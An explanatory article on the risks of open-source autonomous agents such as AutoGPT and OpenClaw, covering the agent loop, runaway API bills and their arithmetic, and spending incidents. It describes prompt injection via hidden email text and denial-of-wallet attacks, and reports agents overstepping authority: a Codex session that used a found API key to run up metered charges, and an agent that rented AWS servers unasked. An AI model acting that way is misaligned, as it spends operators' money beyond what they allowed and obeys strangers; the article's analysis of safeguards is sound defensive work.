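# Risks of open-source autonomous AI agents: runaway costs, unintended actions and misuse

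## What an open-source autonomous agent is and what can go wrong with it

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next. While a chatbot waits for the user after each answer, an agent can carry on for minutes or days, and it can act outside the conversation by sending email, editing files, running programs and buying things. An agent is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone download, change and run it.

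Two of these programs have drawn most of the attention. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT in March 2023, and it was where many people first saw a language model work unattended. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, and it spread much further. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, people use the agent through chat apps they already have to send email, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights.

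The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that installs it, gives it its goal and access, and pays its bills. Operators have received unexpected bills, and their agents have taken actions they never asked for. Strangers can also take control of an agent, and some operators intend harm from the start.

### The agent loop

When OpenClaw's developers announced version 2.0, they suggested a simple first job for it: watch an inbox for email from the children's school, and send a message on Telegram, a messaging app, whenever something important comes in. Suppose a parent types that request into a phone. A computer at home runs the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, holds the memory and carries out the actions. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.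 The work then goes like this:

1. The harness puts together the context, meaning all the text it will send to the model in one call. The context holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (search the mail, read a message, send a Telegram message), notes from memory and the parent's request.
2. The harness sends the context to the model's provider along with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and charges the key's owner.
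3. The model produces text. This can be a reply to the parent or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run one named tool with certain inputs. Here it is a tool call: search for messages from the school since yesterday.
4. The harness checks the form of the request, logs in to the mailbox with credentials the parent has stored, and runs the search. Three subject lines come back.
5. The harness adds the request and its result to the context and sends the whole text, now longer, to the model again.

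On the second call, the model outputs a request for the full text of one of the three messages. On the third, it outputs a request for the harness to send a Telegram message saying that maths homework is due Thursday. On the fourth, it outputs an ordinary sentence with no tool call, and the harness stops. The one reminder takes four model calls and three actions.

The cycle is much the same across products. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software. *Agent loop*, from the OpenClaw developers' documentation, gives a matching sequence of intake, context assembly, model call, tool execution and storage of the result.

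The model only takes in and puts out text, so it has no direct access to the mailbox. Its only information about the parent's history and tools is what the harness writes into the context, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* says is true of every agent of this kind. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven components: the user interface, a gateway that routes messages, the runtime that coordinates tasks, the reasoning engine, the skill system, the memory, and the nodes that act on the computer. The language model serves only as the reasoning engine. The other six components make up the harness, which acts with whatever authority the operator has given it.

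That authority comes in several forms. The API key lets the agent spend money on model calls. Mail and other accounts let it communicate in the operator's name. Access to files lets it read, change and delete them. Shell access is the broadest, because the shell is the command line through which a program can start almost any other program on the machine. An agent with an unrestricted shell can do most of what its operator could do at the keyboard.

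Developers can confine the shell to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. OpenClaw offers both full access and a sandboxed mode. But a sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with the program, and that tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens, and nothing in the basic design tracks spending or checks for progress. Developers have to add those safeguards themselves. OpenClaw has a time limit, which by default is 48 hours for each attempt with a given model. The clock restarts if an attempt fails and the harness falls back on another model, and an operator can remove the limit by setting it to zero.

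Step 5 has another weakness, which is that the parent's request and the school's email both reach the model as text in the same context. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but these labels are only guidance. If a stranger's email contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may act on it.

### Two kinds of openness

"Open" can describe the harness, the model or both. AutoGPT at its release was an open harness that called a closed model. Anyone could read and change its code, but it used OpenAI's GPT-4 for every step, and the operator needed a paid OpenAI account. In this arrangement, a company controls access to the model and can train it to refuse certain requests, monitor how it is used, charge for each token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word) and cancel the operator's API key.

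An open harness can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. An operator who runs such a model on their own hardware pays for machines and electricity rather than tokens, and has no key that a provider could cancel. Many operators instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which bills them and can cut them off, but they can take the same model to another host.

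OpenClaw allows all of these. Wang and colleagues describe a software layer that makes models interchangeable, so the harness can call OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, or switch to the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, depending on performance, cost or availability. Attributing an incident to OpenClaw alone is therefore incomplete, because the same harness with a different model may refuse a task that the first model carried out, or make a mistake that the first would have avoided.

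Companies also publish the code of their agents. OpenAI does so for Codex CLI, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the harness works with any model behind a compatible interface. The newsletter writer rickhigh describes two more harnesses that companies have made public, Grok Build from SpaceXAI and DeepSeek Harness. A company may therefore give away the harness and sell the model, or give away both.

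### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 appeared. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program broke the work into smaller tasks, searched the web and saved files. AutoGPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It received press coverage but caused no damage.

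Auto-GPT's developers described it on the project's introductory page as "just an experiment". They told users that it was expensive to run and might do poorly in complex business settings. The program normally asked for approval as it worked, but a "continuous mode" removed this step. The developers warned, correctly on both counts, that this mode might make the AI "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

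AutoGPT often repeated the same subtask at its operator's expense, and it presented invented information as fact. Many developers blamed its poor memory. The model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the program lost track of what it had already done. A journalist who asked it for a public figure's email address did not get the right one. The company behind AutoGPT still raised $12 million from investors in October 2023. The project has since become a platform for building agents, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records about 178,000 stars for it on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks that users add with one click, so they measure attention better than use.

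Models then improved and became easier to connect to other software. In 2023, OpenAI gave its models a standard way to request a function call, and in late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking models to tools. By the time Steinberger published his project as Warelay on 24 November 2025, much of what had been difficult for AutoGPT had become easier. The project became Clawdbot in January 2026, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the name resembled its trademark Claude, and OpenClaw three days later.

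OpenClaw had 117,532 stars on 30 January, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 247,000 by 2 March. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in the same weeks and added to the excitement. In mid-February, the buyer of the $70 million web address ai.com was advertising an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. The programmer Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name. At about the same time, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. According to OpenClaw's website, that foundation now employs the core team, keeps the software under the permissive MIT licence and has OpenAI among its donors.

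OpenClaw runs the same basic loop as AutoGPT. It mostly changed where the loop runs and when it starts. People talk to it through 29 channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so giving an agent a job feels like texting a colleague. It keeps a memory of preferences, people and projects across conversations. It also accepts skills, which are add-ons containing instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a task. Other users write and share skills, and the agent can also write its own.

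The remaining addition is that OpenClaw runs unprompted. According to its documentation, the harness starts a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. Each heartbeat sends the model an instruction to read a checklist file, if there is one, and follow it. When nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code and the harness discards the reply. At the half-hourly setting, with no limit on hours, there can be up to 48 heartbeats a day, each a full turn of the agent that uses tokens. If the checklist exists but is empty, the harness skips the call. If the file is missing, the call goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The agent can also edit the checklist when its operator asks it to, and so write instructions for its own later runs.

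Someone who ran AutoGPT in 2023 started it by hand and would often have been watching the screen. OpenClaw, by contrast, may start working while its operator is asleep, acting on a note from last month and with access to the family email.

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's closed product, and rates the two about equal on most capabilities. It finds the important differences in memory and supervision. ChatGPT Agent typically works within one session, asks before it sends an email and blocks bank transfers. OpenClaw offers approvals but does not require its operator to use them. The paper concludes that OpenClaw amplifies the existing risks of agents but adds no new category of risk. Trend Micro sells protection against such software and has no obvious reason to play down the danger, so this fairly restrained conclusion deserves some weight.

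Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), 933 developers contributed to it. The installer now uses whatever is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models, and new users finish the set-up by chatting with the agent. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for people who could not run a command line. Version 2.0 makes it much easier for those people to install, and reviewers complained that its security defaults had not improved to match.

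### Telling the harms apart

Mishaps with agents can be sorted by whether the operator wanted the result and whether an outsider was steering the agent. This is more useful than grouping them all as AI "going rogue", as news reports tend to do.

| | No outsider steering | An outsider steering |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator did not want the result** | Unintended action | Hijack |
| **The operator wanted the result, and it harms others** | Misuse | Rare: the outsider has little to add |

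In a hypothetical case, a pottery teacher named Marta has given an agent access to her email account, which has a thousand contacts. One morning, they all receive a message from her address.

Perhaps Marta had written "tell everyone Thursday's class is off" and meant her twelve pupils. The model interpreted "everyone" as everyone in the address book, and the harness sent the email. This was an unintended action, because no outsider was involved and each step looked reasonable given the one before.

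Suppose a user, Marta, asks her agent only to summarize her new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line in white letters on a white background that instructs any AI assistant reading it to forward a payment link to every contact. The model treats the line as an instruction. This is a hijack, in which an outsider makes someone else's agent serve the outsider's purpose. The technique is called prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and take it for an instruction.

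In the last version, Marta makes up a flood at her studio and tells the agent to write each contact a personal appeal for donations, which it does. This is misuse, because the agent works perfectly and Marta uses it to deceive people.

The mail provider's records would look much the same in all three versions, with a thousand messages sent from Marta's account through the same software and with the same password. An investigator would need the agent's context and the instructions in it to tell them apart. The three versions also need different remedies. A confirmation prompt on Marta's phone, "Send this to 1,000 people?", would have stopped the cancelled class and very probably the payment link, but not the flood, because Marta would have pressed yes.

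OpenAI arrived at a similar division in January 2025, when it launched a web-browsing agent under the potentially confusing product name Operator. In OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), its staff sorted the risks by whether the user, the model or the website was "misaligned", that is, the source of the harm. They then measured each one separately:

- **Mistakes.** On 100 everyday tasks without safeguards, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, among them an email to the wrong recipient. Asking the user for confirmation cut the risk by roughly 90%.
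- **Harmful requests.** The agent refused 97% of the harmful agentic tasks in an internal test.
- **Prompt injection.** In 31 test scenarios the model was susceptible 62% of the time without protection and 23% with it.

These figures come from small tests of a model that is long out of date, but they show that a safeguard against one harm may do little against another. Confirmations and monitoring were also part of OpenAI's product, not the model itself, so an operator who builds on an open harness has neither unless they choose to add them.

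The boundaries between these categories are sometimes unclear. Suppose Marta tells the agent to fill Thursday's class "whatever it takes", and it spams a thousand people. She wanted a full class, not a spam campaign, so this counts as an unintended action, though a careless one. But if the same thing happened last week and she left the instruction in place, it is hard to argue that she did not want it. Cases involving outsiders can also be hard to classify. An agent that misreads an honest email from a supplier has made its own mistake, since the supplier was not trying to steer it. Prompt injection is less clear. OpenAI's document lists it under hostile websites and later calls it a category of model mistake. Both make some sense, because the attack needs an attacker and a model that follows the attacker's instructions.

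Runaway cost does not have its own cell in the table because it is a kind of damage. It can arise in either of the cells where the operator did not want the result, since money the operator chose to spend is an ordinary expense. Marta's mail provider might block her after the first fifty messages while the agent retries all night, with Marta paying for a model call each time. Or a stranger's email might set the agent a pointless, endless task to run up her bill.

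## How an agent's API bill runs away

An agent's API bill has run away when spending continues without bringing the task closer to completion and no working limit stops it. Even a small bill can run away, as when an agent spends $6 overnight requesting the same page from a dead website. A job that uses $900 to translate an archive, as the operator planned, is expensive but not a case of runaway cost.

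Agents can also run up a shocking bill while doing useful work. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, describes a startup that kept getting emails about excess charges, but nobody was watching the total until Pike added up the weekly spending on coding agents and got $10,000. A colleague was shipping 30 code changes in a day, and customers were getting quick improvements. Pike noted that the same money would hire a pretty good engineer, and the company cut the spending sharply within a couple of days.

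### Why cost outgrows the number of steps

Model providers charge for both input and output text, and the harness resends the whole context with every call. If an agent fetches a web page at step 3, the operator pays for that page again at every later step.

Call the starting context P, and let each step add T tokens, made up of the model's request and the tool's result. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N−1)T. Adding these up gives N lots of P, plus T multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to N−1:

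**Total input tokens = N·P + N(N−1)/2·T**

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that inflate agents' bills, uses the same formula. The first term rises in proportion to the number of calls, but the second rises with the square of that number. Teaching material from the Stevens Institute of Technology describes this growth as "the most dangerous economic trap in agent design".

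Suppose an agent makes one call per step and starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and memory. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, which every later call processes again. After 11 steps, the starting context and the accumulated history have each contributed 110,000 tokens to the total, and from then on the history contributes more. A run of 200 steps processes 41.8 million tokens, of which 2 million are starting context and 39.8 million are history. Doubling the run to 400 steps multiplies the total by 3.9, to 163.6 million.

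Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the full input price, the 200-step run costs $334 and the 400-step run $1,309. The cost per call rises from 8 cents for the first to $6.46 for the 400th, which has 808,000 tokens of context. Output adds only $8 over 400 steps if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step. *Behold Mythos!* says that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, accepts up to a million input tokens, so histories this long are technically possible.

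Real runs are less even than the formula assumes, and a large item adds more to the bill the earlier it arrives. If an agent reads a 50,000-token log file at step 10 of a 200-step run, the harness sends the file another 190 times, which adds $76 at full price. Reading the same file at step 190 adds $4.

### Discounts and shorter histories

Few operators of long-running agents need to pay full price for all this repetition. Providers can cache text, keeping the results of processing it, and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back usually costs 10% of the normal price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had cut the price of reading cached text by 75% with Fable 5.1, which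 should make long-running agents cheaper. On Fable 5.2, reading a cached token costs 2.5% of the normal price, or 20 cents per million tokens.

The table applies this to the example. The caching column assumes that the harness stores every new token once, at 1.25 times the input price, and reads everything else from the cache. The last column assumes that there is no caching and that the harness limits the context to 50,000 tokens.

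| Steps | Input tokens with full history | Full price | Ideal caching | Context held to 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41.8 million | $334 | $12 | $77 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $1,309 | $41 | $157 |

Caching removes more than 95% of the cost here, but the bill still grows in much the same way, since doubling the steps multiplies it by 3.3. The discount applies only while the beginning of the text stays identical, so a harness that writes the current time at the top of every context loses it. A pause longer than the cache's lifetime also loses it.

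Limiting the context to a fixed size caps the price of each call, so twice the steps cost about twice as much. The harness can do this by dropping old steps or replacing them with a summary. Both methods change the text, so the operator has to pay to fill the cache again, and the savings from caching and from a smaller context don't simply add together.

### AutoGPT's forgetful loops

In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, which limited how much history AutoGPT could include in each call. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so a call with 6,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost 24 cents, and fifty such calls cost $12. Once the context was full, later calls could not cost much more than earlier ones, so the total bill grew roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

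AutoGPT stayed within its context limit by leaving out older steps, which helps explain why it repeated itself. If the context contained no trace of an earlier web search, running the same search again was a reasonable next step. The new result eventually dropped out of the context too, and AutoGPT could then repeat the search, without anyone's approval if it was in continuous mode.

Current models have room for more than a hundred times as much history, which makes this sort of forgetting less likely. The extra room can also make a loop more expensive, because each turn can carry hundreds of thousands of tokens.

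### Loops that nothing stops

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an infinite agentic loop, which is a cycle of model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents that no effective limit stops. Such a loop may still end by luck, or when the operator's credit runs out. Agents normally repeat steps, so the risk depends on how the program decides whether to continue.

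Retries are a common cause of runaway bills. LiteRAG, one of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can parse the reply. The code discards the parsing error and sets no limit on retries, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake gets the same request indefinitely. Tool errors can cause a similar loop when an agent keeps repeating a failed request.

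Sometimes only the model can end the loop. In Bisheng, another open-source project, one function keeps calling the model as long as its replies include a web search request, with no limit on rounds or time. Each round adds the request and a tool message to the history, so each call is larger than the last. A virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes has a similar weakness. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply is not empty.

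Two agents can also keep prompting each other to respond. One asks for clarification, the other supplies it and asks for confirmation, and each treats the message it receives as new work. This can continue without either agent malfunctioning, because the program has no rule for ending the conversation.

Most frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, provide limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error after a maximum number of turns. Developers sometimes leave these limits out or switch them off, but they can also put a working limit in the wrong place. For example, a writing agent might be limited to ten model calls per draft, while a second agent reviews each draft and can send it back. The writer never makes an eleventh call on a draft, but the number of drafts has no limit, so each rejection sets off up to ten more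 calls. OpenClaw's 48-hour limit has a similar gap because its clock restarts.

### How common the flaw is

To look for such loops, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses an agent's code without running it. They collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, each with at least one star, and excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The search then went through these stages:

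1. IAL-Scan translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops and limits. This lets it compare projects that use any of eight frameworks, whose loops often do not look like loops in the code.
2. It builds a graph of which operation can lead to which other, and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps a cycle if the running agent can reach it, if it repeats something costly or makes the history grow, and if no effective limit covers the whole of it. This left 340 candidates in 264 projects.
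4. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out candidates that look harmless, which left 74.
5. Two of the researchers independently examined all 74.

They confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the program had failed to recognise, such as a default maximum in the framework. The confirmed loops fell into six patterns:

| What repeats | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
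| Retries | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a larger workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the process | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 loops could exhaust the operator's API budget. The same number could tie up the model service, and 19 could fill the context window. These figures come from reading the code, not from actual bills.

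The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but this is a lower bound on the share that contain the flaw, because IAL-Scan finds only loops that are visible in the code. An agent that tries a series of slightly different useless ideas can waste just as much money, but Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases. The program also covers only Python, so it could not have analysed OpenClaw, which is written mainly in TypeScript.

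Even within its scope, IAL-Scan misses some loops. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the language model filtered the results differently, and the second and third runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The researchers also compared the results with those of two simpler AI-based methods and found seven real loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and they did not check the other 6,285 for missed loops in the same way.

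Zhang and colleagues cite a very different result from a team that ran 20 open-source agents on generated inputs and found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources in 16 of them. The sample is small and not all the flaws were loops, so 80% is no better an estimate of the general rate. The gap between the results suggests that reading code finds only part of the problem. But a flaw in the code may never cause a bill. Some of these projects have a single star and perhaps no regular users, and the study does not measure how often a loop runs away.

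### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known example of a runaway bill is a story about two agents that talked to each other for 11 days and cost their operator $47,000. The writer Goryachev identifies its author as Teja Kusireddy and traces its spread to an article in Tech Startups on 14 November 2025. Many later versions present the story as fact. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia writes that the "number is real" and uses the case to explain safeguards. The post ends by promoting a guide to AI agents.

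ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises GetOnStack's account of its own runaway costs. The company's team had connected four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and nothing limited the exchange. Weekly costs rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240, then $18,400 before the team found and stopped the loop.

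Those four figures add up to $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 of the headline total unexplained. Anhaia repeats both the weekly figures and the total without noting the difference. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as charges that arrived later, but neither account gives one. According to ZenML, the team identified the problem in the fourth week, but Anhaia says they learned of it from the monthly invoice.

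GetOnStack also had a commercial interest in the story, because it was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure. ZenML notes that the account doubles as a product pitch and that nobody has independently validated the company's claims about the product. None of these accounts includes an invoice or confirmation from the model provider.

The event itself is plausible. Spending $47,000 in 11 days is about $3 a minute. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Anhaia lists for a mid-range Claude model, two agents could reach that rate by making one call every six seconds between them, each with 100,000 tokens of context. Conversations between agents without a limit on turns account for 14 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed. The story therefore illustrates fairly well how such a loop works, but it is poor evidence of what one costs.

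### Bills without a loop

An agent can also waste money when every run ends normally. OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeats can each send the model the entire accumulated conversation, which may be long. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars per day*, from February 2026, describes a user whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens to an expensive Claude Opus model each time it checked for pending tasks, such as a reminder to buy milk. The agent made about 25 of these checks overnight, in effect only to find out whether it was daytime. Each cost about $0.75, and the user paid $18.75 in total.

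The arithmetic is consistent, and a full week of such checks would cost about $250. But Notebookcheck took the account from a post on X, so it shows what one configuration could cost, not what a typical user paid. A firmer example comes from the German computer magazine c't, which spent over $100 in one day testing OpenClaw, though that sum probably includes useful work as well as waste. Notebookcheck's highest figure comes from Reddit users, who reported $8 every 30 minutes for an agent reading new posts on Moltbook, which comes to $384 a day.

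When an agent is scheduled to wake every half hour, a five-minute cache expires before the next check, so the operator pays at least the full price for the whole context again. On Fable 5.2, 120,000 tokens cost 96 cents at full price and 2.4 cents from the cache. A one-hour cache would last until the next check, but filling it costs twice the normal price. An operator can also use a cheaper model for background checks, as Notebookcheck recommends, or start them with a much smaller context.

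Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, attribute much of OpenClaw's token use to the same resending of text. They write that each conversation reloads configuration files, memory and the full history, which makes even simple requests expensive. They also mention, without giving a source, a simple query that used millions of tokens and cost several hundred dollars because the model repeatedly fetched a whole file.

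The overnight bill came from the number of wake-ups and the size of the context, so a step limit would not have helped the user. Each wake-up could finish after a single model call, well within any sensible limit.

### Limits and unfinished work

A step limit ends a run after a set number of model calls. In the earlier example, a limit of 50 steps caps the worst case at 2.95 million tokens, or $24 at Fable 5.2's full price. A limit of 100 raises that to 10.9 million tokens, or $87. Because cost grows so quickly with the length of a run, even a fairly generous limit prevents the largest bills.

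A low limit also stops work that was going well. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that allowed five consecutive rounds of tool use on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all 60 at the sixth round. A replacement rule that accounts for how fast the retained history is growing interrupted none. They designed that rule using the same 60 workflows, so the result somewhat overstates how well it works. Fixed spending caps can be just as badly timed. In another of their tests, a ten-cent budget stopped nine of 24 workflows, each with nine of its ten milestones complete.

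Anhaia suggests stopping an agent when it calls the same tool with the same input twice. This can catch a simple loop almost immediately without interrupting long but varied work. It also stops legitimate repetition, such as checking whether a file has finished uploading, so Anhaia recommends a higher threshold for some tools. The rule would not catch two agents that phrase their questions slightly differently each time.

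Time limits are easy to understand but only loosely related to cost. An agent may spend an hour waiting for a program to compile and use almost no tokens, and a time limit could end that job just before it finishes. An agent caught in a fast loop can run up a large bill in the same hour. At one call every ten seconds, OpenClaw's default 48-hour limit allows 17,280 calls. With 50,000 tokens of context each, those calls would cost $6,912 at Fable 5.2's full price, or about $173 if the harness read almost everything from the cache.

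Shortening the history reduces the cost of each call, but the agent can lose information it needs, depending on how the harness shortens it. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with old tool results deleted, and with short factual summaries in their place. On tasks that did not depend on the old results, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. The sessions were short, and the formula implies a larger difference in long ones. On tasks that did need earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. With deletion, they completed only 2 of 12 with each provider, a failure much like AutoGPT's.

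Even with good summaries, a loop can continue indefinitely. If an agent's context stays at 50,000 tokens, each uncached call on Fable 5.2 costs 40 cents. Hou and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit history size, turns and retries, and they want frameworks to apply default limits across the whole repeated path, including any agents it calls. Scheduled wake-ups need a separate daily limit because each one starts a new run with a new count.

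## Unauthorised spending and attacks on the operator's budget

A limit on an agent's steps or tokens covers only the model calls that its harness makes. An agent with shell access can also spend money by, for example, running a script that calls a paid service or renting a server, if it can reach the necessary keys and passwords. Operators often don't say what spending they have authorised. If Marta, the pottery teacher, gives her agent a card number so that it can reorder clay, the agent can spend everything in the account, although she only meant it to buy a few bags.

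Two incidents from 2026 show how expensive this gap can be. Neither agent was simply stuck in a loop. Nearly everything known about both incidents comes from the people involved.

### The Codex session that found a key

In mid-July 2026, a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex CLI. The developer later described the setup on OpenAI's forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026). The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit but no charge per token. The developer told each session to keep working until its batch was complete and not to use the ChatGPT website. The instructions did not mention OpenAI's API, which charges by the token, because the developer had no plan to use it.

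After one session used up its subscription allowance, it wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's API, according to dev112. The scripts paid with a key from the configuration file of the developer's own app, a few folders above the one where the session was running. The agent checked that it could reach OpenAI's servers and also let the scripts use Google's Gemini, with another key from the same file. Both companies billed the developer. OpenAI's usage export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in one day, costing about $453. The July bill was $812, although the developer had entered a monthly limit of $600.

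The requests averaged about 32,000 tokens and 24 cents each. They were part of the assigned work, so a check for repeated actions would probably not have flagged them. Codex's request log did not record the API calls because separate programs made them. The developer discovered the spending on the billing page.

The charges are better documented than their cause. The developer cites invoices, the usage export and numbered lines from the session's transcript. In the saved file, the first script appears at the start and the message about the subscription limit at the end, the reverse of the order in dev112's account. The session may have hit a limit more than once, but the claim that it switched to the API because of the limit rests largely on dev112's word. OpenAI's support staff confirmed only that the company would bill such scripts as API usage. Its forum staff later said that internal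 teams were reviewing the issue.

The developer had authorised the agent to finish the batch on the subscription. The API key belonged to the app, and nobody had given the key to the agent or told the agent not to use it. In the forum discussion, one participant called this user error and compared the key to an unprotected treasure chest. Another wrote that access to the key "was effectively treated as authority to incur cost", which dev112 considered a better summary than anything in the original post.

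Developers want agents to look for another route when one is blocked. If Codex can't reach GitHub through one protocol, for example, it may try another, and its operator is usually glad that it did. Switching protocols is free, but this workaround moved the work from a subscription to a metered account. The developer had expected the agent to ask first because Claude Code, a different coding agent made by Anthropic, had always done so in their experience.

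### The bill for scanning DN42

DN42 is a hobby network whose volunteers practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) records an exchange that began on 9 May 2026, when an account calling itself a friendly AI agent asked the volunteers to register it so that it could index the network. The agent wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, where programmers store and share their work. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The volunteers told it to ask its owner for permission.

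*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI help, summarises the rest of Lan Tian's account. After the operator gave permission, the agent proposed to scan a range of about 10³⁶ addresses every hour from five large AWS servers. One volunteer estimated that scanning just one of the range's 72 quadrillion standard blocks would take on the order of a thousand years. The agent rented the servers anyway, then pressed the volunteers to hurry because the machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour".

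The operator shut the agent down after about a day, complaining of charges on a card. An email to the DN42 mailing list then gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in cryptocurrency. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, reports that AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. The operator said the bill was high because the agent had deployed the same template repeatedly, creating duplicate servers and other services each time.

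This story is harder to check than the Codex one. Kelly points out that the agent's original request is behind a login and the email is missing from the public archive, so the $6,531 is the operator's own figure. One DN42 participant suspected a scam on the first day, partly because of the deadline, and the later request for cryptocurrency fits that suspicion. If the account is true, the agent spent heavily on an impossible task, and its repeated deployments were at least partly a loop.

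Unlike the Codex developer, this operator had deliberately given the agent a key for buying cloud services. Some spending on AWS was therefore authorised, but the operator seems not to have specified how much. The agent's instructions covered writing code in a repository, so it asked for permission to do that, although it cost nothing. According to the published account, it rented the servers on its own initiative.

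*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on a computer. The agent fixed it but also signed Posta up for AWS services, although he had not authorised any purchase.

Outsiders also tried to increase the DN42 operator's costs. Lan Tian writes that once the volunteers had seen the scanning plan, they tacitly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and AWS money. They gave it pointless calculations and sent it to a website designed to feed nonsense to AI systems. The agent recognised the nonsense as random words. It is unclear how much this added to the operator's costs.

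### Denial of wallet

The volunteers had improvised a denial-of-wallet attack, which makes the victim pay for needless computation. The term comes from cloud services that charge by use, where a cheap request from an attacker can create a larger cost for the victim. To attack an agent this way, an attacker only has to get text into its context and does not need the operator's key. If the text contains instructions, the attack is a form of prompt injection, but long text costs the operator money even without them.

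Zhang and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker controls the replies of an outside service that the operator has already connected to the agent, such as a document search. The attacker cannot change the task, the harness or the budget, but can raise the bill by adding text to the replies, which the operator then pays for at every later call. The attacker can also use the replies to get the model to write more or to encourage the agent to keep making requests.

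The researchers demonstrated the effect by having agents search three pages of results for a document. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first reply only, each of the three later calls contained just over 400 more tokens than in a harmless session. When they padded every reply, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agents completed the task in all eight sessions, so an operator who looked only at the results would not have noticed anything.

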